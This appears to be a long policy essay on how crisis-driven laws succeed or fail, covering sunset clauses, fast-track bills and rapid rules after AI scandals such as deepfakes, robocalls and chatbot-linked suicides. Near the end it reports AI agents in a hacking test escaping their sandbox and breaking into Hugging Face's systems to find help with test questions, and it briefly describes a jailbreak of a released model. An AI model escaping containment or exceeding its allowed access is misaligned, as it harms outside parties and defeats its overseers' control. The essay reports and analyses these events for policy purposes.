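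The two explanations are compatible. Congress borrowed a rule without checking whether it fitted, which is the kind of mistake people make in a hurry. The board made the rule more expensive two years later, when the emergency was over. It relaxed the standard for smaller companies in 2006, and Congress exempted the smallest in 2010.

### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano later called her argument the "iron law of financial regulation". *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) summarises it as a theory that major financial laws come from populist, panicked overreactions to crises. Romano expects legislators to act in a crisis because voters and the press will demand it, so she proposes that every emergency financial law should expire after about five or six years unless Congress renews it. By then people should know what caused the crisis and what the law has done. Without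 an expiry date, she argues, a mistake can become almost permanent, because a repeal needs the approval of both chambers and the president.

Coffee (2012) disagrees, arguing in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that the danger is industry weakening a reform after it passes. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, wealthy groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Investors are scattered, so in ordinary times the financial industry usually gets its way. A crisis gives an ambitious politician a reason to organise them, and reform passes. Public attention then fades, and the industry weakens the new law through lax rules, timid enforcement and eventual amendment. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. He thinks a sunset clause would give the industry an opportunity to get rid of what remained of the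 law.

Coffee finds some evidence for his view in the years after the 2008 crash. The Dodd-Frank Act told regulators to restrain incentive pay in finance, but by 2018 they had adopted no rule to do so. Congress also raised the threshold for automatic close supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that the first figure was probably too low but suspects that the second is too high. Europe passed its reforms more slowly and weakened them much less. He attributes this to the European Union's divided politics, in which no single election puts a law's opponents in charge.

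Romano replied that investors are less helpless than Coffee supposes. Unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all the time, and businesses often disagree with one another, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She also found Coffee's position inconsistent, because he expects regulators to repair a bad crisis law but describes them as too close to the industry to enforce a good one. A sunset review would at least be public, with hearings and reporters present.

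This is a good argument against leaving all repairs to regulators, but it does not remove Coffee's worry. The obstacles that make a law hard to repeal also make it hard to renew. Section 215 ended in 2020 although neither chamber had voted to end it. Many people would welcome that bias towards expiry in a surveillance power, but it also lets companies escape a duty by delaying its renewal. A safety duty on AI developers would have the same weakness.

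### The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991

Britain passed the Dangerous Dogs Act after a series of dog attacks in 1991. The bill went through all its stages in the House of Commons in one day. Section 1 makes it illegal to own, sell or breed certain types of dog, however the individual dog behaves, as the law firm Penningtons (2018) explains. The banned types were originally the pit bull terrier, the Japanese tosa, the dogo Argentino and the fila Brasileiro. An owner can keep such a dog only with an exemption. A police officer decides whether a dog belongs to a banned type by comparing its physical features with a description, so the ban may cover a gentle crossbreed but not an aggressive dog of another breed.

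Dogs attack more than 200,000 people in England every year, according to the Law Gazette. In 2018 a House of Commons committee investigated the breed ban in the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 and called for a single law on dog control to replace a patchwork of statutes. Blue Cross, a pet charity, quotes the committee's conclusion that changing the breed rules was "desirable, achievable and would better protect the public". An officer can enforce the ban by checking a dog's shape before it has hurt anyone, but shape is a poor guide to which dogs will bite. Parliament wrote a better rule, based on behaviour, in the same rushed bill. Section 3 makes owners liable when a dog of any breed is dangerously out of control.

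The government made a similar choice 32 years later, in September 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a ban on a fifth type, the XL Bully, after more attacks. The ban took effect on 31 December. *Dangerous Dogs* (Weir, 2024) calls it another reactive measure. The Animal Sentience Committee, which advises ministers on animal welfare, found that the government had acted under substantial pressure and without adequate data. Defra's *Government Response to Animal Sentience Committee* accepted that the evidence was limited and that more dogs had received exemptions than officials had expected. But officials had had three decades to collect better figures. The committee complained that a taskforce on responsible ownership had been allowed to stagnate, which left the law with an "evidence void".

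An AI law could go wrong in the same way if it banned models above a certain size because the model in the latest accident was large. Size is easy to check, but it may not be what made the model dangerous.

### How much of this is due to speed?

A fair test would compare hasty laws with slow ones on the same subject, and nobody has done this for a large sample. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University, comes closest. It compares how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some responses were cosmetic measures that hid inaction, while others created new incentives, increased disclosure, reorganised agencies or tightened standards.

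The editors were cautious about the idea that crises cause regulation. In a presentation on the project, Wiener (2014) said that they "sometimes" do. He pointed to surprise and an identifiable victim and villain as factors, and suggested that an accident may cause more scandal in a safe society than in a dangerous one. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traced the pattern back to the mining disasters, railway accidents and cholera outbreaks of the nineteenth century. The book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), still describes its many examples only as "arguably" crisis-driven. If the same kind of shock can lead to a serious reform in one country and an empty gesture in another, the shock does not determine the quality of the law.

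Slow rule-making can also fail badly. Romano's own example is Basel II, the bank standards that preceded Basel III. Experts negotiated it from 1998 to 2004, with no banking crisis at home and little press attention. She argues that the Basel rules encouraged banks around the world to invest heavily in mortgage securities, which made the 2008 crash worse. She blames politics and the impossibility of predicting how banks would adapt. AI regulators would face both problems too, however long they took. By contrast, American banks began to reopen the week after Congress rushed through the Emergency Banking Act of 1933, which had been partly drafted in advance.

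Haste does seem to have caused one group of faults. Members could not read the PATRIOT Act, nobody properly estimated the cost of section 404, and senators turned a disclosure rule on loans into a ban without discussing it. With a few more weeks, Congress might have avoided all of these. The type-based definition of a dangerous dog and the transfer of a banking rule to every public company were errors in the proposals themselves. Haste made them harder to notice, but someone could have found them years earlier by testing the text on ordinary cases. The abuse of section 215 had a third cause, secrecy, which neither a better draft nor a longer debate would have removed.

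### Which safeguards have a record?

Sunset clauses have the longest record, although most of it comes from ordinary government. In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed laws requiring periodic reviews of their agencies, with abolition as the default. The studies Romano cites found that the reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Many states later dropped the reviews because they took too much time and money, but more than 20 still have some version. At the federal level, Congress created the commodity futures regulator in 1974 with an expiry date and has kept renewing it. Most of these assessments are qualitative, and they show that legislators seldom use a sunset clause to abolish anything important.

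An expiry date alone can therefore become a formality. Romano would add written criteria for judging the law, a review panel of independent experts with its own budget, and a timetable that forces a vote on the panel's advice. She doubts that an agency would ever recommend ending its own powers.

Britain combined a sunset clause with a compulsory review in 2014. Parliament took four days that July to pass an emergency law on the storage of phone and internet records, after a European court struck down the rules behind the existing system. The law was to expire at the end of 2016, and it required the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, David Anderson, to report well before then. He published a long report in June 2015, and Parliament passed a full replacement in November 2016. Critics of surveillance did not get what they wanted, since the new law kept the main powers and extended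 some, but members had two years to consider it and a detailed study to draw on.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) had recommended safeguards of this kind five years earlier. The committee looked at the Dangerous Dogs Act and several anti-terrorism laws, and concluded that governments should use fast-track procedures only in exceptional circumstances, according to UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009). It asked that a minister explain the need for speed to the House, in a statement that does not take time away from debate on the bill. Washminster's *Fast track legislation* (2009), a blog post on the report, reproduces part of the list of questions the minister should answer. These include why the fast track is necessary, whether existing law would be enough, whether outsiders have had a say, and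 whether the bill has a sunset clause and arrangements for review.

The government accepted the recommendation in January 2010, and ministers now publish their answers with each fast-tracked bill. This takes very little time, but it does not stop a government that is determined to fast-track. In 2019 the committee was still calling the routine fast-tracking of laws for Northern Ireland "constitutionally unacceptable", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets 'constitutionally unacceptable' fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*.

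Inquiries have done more to provide ideas for later laws than to restrain hasty ones. In 2019, New Zealand's government adopted a gun ban that a 1997 review had proposed. The US Senate's long investigation of Wall Street in the early 1930s led to securities laws that, according to Coffee, lasted almost unchanged for half a century. But an inquiry's value depends on the independence of the people who run it. Romano regards the same investigation as a show staged to blame the crash on fraud, and says it spent much of its time on bankers' salaries and tax returns.

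The case for narrow scope is mostly common sense. According to WiredGov's *Fast-tracking of Brexit Bill should not set a precedent* (2017), the Lords committee relaxed its usual objections to fast-tracking for the 2017 bill that let the government begin leaving the European Union, because the bill was so short and simple. Members can read a two-clause bill in an evening, but not one as long as the PATRIOT Act. A short bill can still have the wrong target, as the ten-section Dangerous Dogs Act did.

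## Which AI scandals have already produced quick rules?

Since 2024, several governments have made new rules within weeks or months of an AI scandal. The scandals involved a cloned voice, faked sexual images of real people, and the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. People could understand the harm without technical training, and most of the victims could be identified. Most of the rules extended an existing law or amended an existing bill.

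### The Biden robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged them to stay home. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording. On 6 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, sent a cease-and-desist warning to two companies accused of originating the calls, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. Two days later the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already restricted calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", so the ruling could take effect at once without a vote in Congress.

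The FCC had also started early. It had opened an inquiry into this question in November 2023 and received comments from 26 state attorneys general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024).

Enforcement has been less impressive. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, but under a different law, for falsifying the caller ID. Kramer said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Jon Polly, a security specialist quoted in ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*, expected the ruling to be hard to enforce, like the existing rules on ordinary robocalls. The ruling is also weaker than a statute, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that federal trial courts need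 not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A bill called the QUIET Act would require callers to disclose AI in robocalls and would raise the penalties for impersonation, but as of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced.

### South Korea and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In late August 2024, South Korean journalists reported on Telegram groups whose members shared faked sexual images of schoolgirls, students and teachers. The National Assembly amended the criminal law on 26 September, effective 16 October. A 2020 law had punished people who made such images only if they intended to distribute them. The amendment removed that condition, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, and made it a crime to possess or view the images. A committee had added the word "knowingly" to the new possession offence, but the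 full Assembly removed it a day later because members feared that offenders would plead ignorance.

The law remains in force. Police recorded 1,202 deepfake sex crimes in 2024 and caught 682 suspects, of whom 548 were teenagers. Longer prison sentences may do little to deter offenders that young.

The American law took longer. In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, made fake nude pictures of several girls at his school. One of them, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, including AI fakes, without their consent. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

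The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. Newsroom America reported on 20 May 2026, the day after the deadline, that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain about a platform that had missed the 48-hour limit.

Digital rights groups such as EFF opposed the Act because it has few safeguards against false takedown requests. A platform with two days to decide may find it easier to delete a lawful picture than to investigate. Trump somewhat strengthened the critics' case in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

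### The Grok images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing and removing images but barely addresses the tools that make them. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material.

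Britain already had several measures under way when the outcry over Grok began. In June 2025, Parliament had made it an offence to create or request non-consensual intimate images, but the offences were not yet in force. They took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The government had announced a ban on "nudification" tools in December, and the Crime and Policing Bill was already before Parliament. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* reports that further amendments to the bill followed the outcry. The bill became law on 29 April.

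According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), the Act makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a nudification tool, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report. Individuals can be prosecuted for defying an order from the regulator, Ofcom, to remove such images. The Act also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to AI services by regulation. They need this power because the 2023 Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that does none of these things is outside it. Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

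Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By mid-October it had not decided whether X broke the law, although it had narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The UK government had said its criticism led to the removal of the image function. But a Reuters investigation, cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), found Grok still producing sexualised images, even when the user said the person depicted had not consented.

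The European Union responded through a package of amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to make compliance easier for companies. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of other AI systems must include adequate safeguards against such use, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). That vote also covered the postponement of other duties under the AI Act, which was part of the same package.

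The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's annual turnover. That afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too early to judge the ban, but the sites and the national authorities responsible for enforcing it had known about it since the summer. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are stopping the spread of such tools.

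Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services, yet X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission opened a case on 26 January 2026, and it was still pending in early December. The criticism of the Commission is fair, but the Act applies to large platforms, and most of it would not cover a small nudification website.

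The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, which would let victims sue people who make or share such images. The Senate passed an earlier version in 2024, after fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, but the House did not pass it. Steptoe's tracker showed no House vote on the new version by August.

Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns Grok's conduct but calls the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A ban on tools is harder to draft than a ban on publishing images, because general image software has many lawful uses.

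### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 early in 2025, and it was close to a final vote when the Raines sued. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.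 People harmed by a violation can sue. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support because late amendments had weakened the bill.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said this could amount to a total ban for minors. Technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill.

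Congress has moved more slowly. In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 chatbot companies about reported deaths and hospital admissions (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month a House subcommittee approved the SAFE Bots Act, which would bar chatbots from posing as doctors or therapists and require them to tell minors that they are AI. The House passed it on 29 June 2026 as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act. In August the package was still awaiting action in the Senate. The GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to verify users' ages, had not passed either chamber.

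### Why were these rules quick?

| Scandal | Rule | Time between them | What the rule built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocalls, January 2024 | FCC ruling, February 2024 | 18 days | A 1991 law and an open inquiry |
| South Korean Telegram groups, August 2024 | Criminal-law change, September 2024 | About a month | A 2020 offence |
| Grok images, around January 2026 | UK Act, April 2026 | About 4 months | A bill already in Parliament |
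| Grok images, around January 2026 | EU ban, approved June 2026 | About 6 months | A package amending the AI Act |
| Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, October 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 12 months | A new bill |
| Fake images in Aledo, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 19 months | A new bill, using the FTC's existing powers |

The fastest rules reinterpreted or amended an existing law, and the two that began as new bills took at least a year. Six cases are too few to prove much, especially since all of them ended in a rule and the timings depend partly on which event is counted as the start. SB 243, for example, took only seven weeks if measured from the Raine lawsuit.

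Few people were willing to defend robocall fraudsters or makers of nudification apps in public, and neither group has a respectable lobby. Some politicians were victims themselves. The European Parliament's president said in October that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of its members, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that when Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, his adviser David Sacks said the administration would leave state laws on child safety alone. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was helping to fund a campaign to override state AI laws, also proposed parental controls and disclosures for minors.

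Opposition grows when a rule restricts more of a company's business, as with AB 1064 and Minnesota's ban, or when a federal bill would override state law. The House subcommittee that approved SAFE Bots by voice vote split 13 to 10 over the broader Kids Online Safety Act.

### What would fit a fake that disrupts an election?

California has already tried to outlaw election fakes quickly. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, and Governor Gavin Newsom promised to outlaw such material. He signed two bills on 17 September. The first, AB 2839, banned deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election and took effect immediately. A federal judge blocked most of it two weeks later because it also restricted parody, and struck it down in August 2025. The second required platforms to remove or label election fakes, and the same judge struck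 it down because it conflicted with federal law.

Several federal bills could run into similar trouble. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates, so courts would have to decide what counts as deception in a political argument. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require only a label on political advertisements that contain substantial AI-generated material. A labeling rule is easier to defend, but an anonymous forger would ignore it.

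A narrower ban would fit the New Hampshire case better. It would cover knowingly false statements about when, where or how to vote, whether or not the speaker used AI. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. Versions of a federal bill on this subject have been before Congress since 2007, so lawmakers already have draft text to work from.

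No criminal law can repair an election after the vote, and even a 48-hour removal deadline may be too slow. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a party leader discussing vote-rigging spread two days before the election. Under a Canadian protocol, a panel of senior civil servants can warn the public during a campaign if an incident threatens a free and fair election. Another country could copy this without regulating speech, but voters would have to trust the officials. The EU also requires generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). The marks could help platforms identify a fake quickly, unless the forger removes them or uses a model that does not add them.

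### What would fit a wave of harm to children?

Drafts for regulating chatbots are further along. The Senate could take up the KIDS Act, other states could copy SB 243, and British ministers could use their new power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicts that they will do so through secondary legislation, which is quicker than a new Act. If several deaths occurred in a short time, Congress might prefer the GUARD Act, whose Senate version as introduced would also bar minors from AI companions. Its age checks would apply to adults too, who might have to provide identity documents to use a chatbot.

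These texts do less to help officials notice a wave of incidents early. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The attorneys general asked companies to report incidents, but their letter is not binding. Legislators could require companies to report a child's death or serious injury within days of learning that a chatbot may have contributed. They could take much of the wording from the incident-reporting rule in California's SB 53.

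## How did governments respond to the frontier AI shocks of 2026?

Unlike the scandals over faked images and chatbots, most of the alarms over frontier models in 2026 had no victims whom voters could picture. They concerned a model's skill at hacking, a company test that got out of control, the fears of people who build AI, and weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The US president and his agencies responded to several of them, once within three days of a model's release, but Congress passed no legislation.

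### From Mythos Preview to the June executive order

President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that this ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' safety tests. For the next year, officials described their AI policy as hands-off.

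In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software, because it judged the model to be so good at hacking. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) quotes an acquaintance in national security: "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

Officials at first disagreed about how seriously to take it. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, recalls that David Sacks, previously the White House's AI chief, suggested Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. Emil Michael, an under-secretary at the Pentagon, argued that other companies' models would soon pose the same cyber risks. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after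 Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But on 17 April, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the meeting a potential thaw.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, nearly 60 days after the Mythos announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and to help pick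 those partners. The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The order named the responsible bodies, but officials still had to build most of the system. It left others to decide in secret, by 1 August, what would trigger the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and relied on existing budgets. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the coming year. The research service also warned that the scheme would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part.

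### The June letter that took two models offline

On 9 June, without waiting for the scheme, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

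Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The White House heard about it, and on Friday 12 June officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The two sides describe that day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the talks had gone on for hours that morning. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. A source in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also said the company had 90 minutes, and added that nobody had mentioned such a threat before.

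The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter, but in the Axios timeline that deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter came. The deadline seems to have applied to the earlier request for a voluntary withdrawal.

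Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

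### Was the letter lawful?

The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires.

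Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. The text cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used that section before. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

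Neither ground fitted the letter well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. It was also doubtful that using Fable counted as an export. A user abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, and Mayer Brown reads this as a sign that legislators thought the government lacked that power.

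Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. But under Commerce's rules, a merely theoretical chance of obtaining a technology does not count as releasing it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, suggesting that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. This would support blocking those answers more readily than cutting off every foreign user. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

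### Who was right about the danger?

Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something with the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order, although the order's review was voluntary and did not yet exist. Another official told Axios on 12 June (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

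Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that regulators would halt nearly all new models if they applied that standard to everyone. The company still accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay two days before the letter.

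Later technical evidence favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the repair.

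Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary in charge of export controls, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the same testing centre. He confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require such a review.

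### The terms of the reversal

The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

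In exchange, Lutnick said, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic described its commitments more specifically, promising the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the whole industry. It also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused more harmless requests from programmers.

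The dispute had shown that there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one. Their draft would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's results are right. Such a score could eventually serve as a checkable trigger for government action.

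Critics with different views on regulation disliked the episode for similar reasons. Rinehart, who thought the administration's earlier approach had been good for innovation, complained of an "ad hoc licensing regime" with secret standards. Ball accepted that companies now needed the government's approval in practice, and wanted Congress to write down the rules. He compared the letter with a decision by the Food and Drug Administration, which must give drug companies written reasons and a chance to appeal. Some critics also blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, said Anthropic's fearmongering had brought the episode on.

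Allied governments had also lost a tool that many were using to find weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, in a national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump had told agencies to ensure that no company could switch off an AI system US forces depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

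After the letter, companies may also feel less free to stay out of the executive order's voluntary scheme. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but they have watched a competitor lose its best products for 18 days. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how officials could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they stayed out. On 26 June, another developer had already limited the release of a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

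### The Hugging Face breach

The next incident, a loss of control, did more damage and drew a slower official response. On 8 July, during tests of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents escaped the isolated system they were running in and reached the internet. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with their test questions. OpenAI describes the actions as unintended. Nobody stopped the agents for days, and OpenAI's staff did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

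Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It told the police and published a notice on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events and found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. The OpenAI agents also attacked one other outside service. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

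OpenAI chose its own remedies. It tightened its controls, hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess the models' behaviour. It admitted that it could have responded faster to some earlier signals. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he believed there had been no malicious intent. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI.

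Commerce shut down a model in June over a jailbreak that harmed nobody, while a real break-in a month later led mainly to a company review. Politics may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration. The tools available to the government also explain some of it. The executive order offers a review before a developer shares a model with outsiders, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. An export licence controls who may use a model, so it would have done little about agents acting inside the developer's own tests.

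### The September alarm in Congress

On 8 September Jacob Coxon wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic after four months and given up shares in the company. Several current employees publicly agreed with him, and one of them, Samuel Marks, said human extinction could come within a few years.

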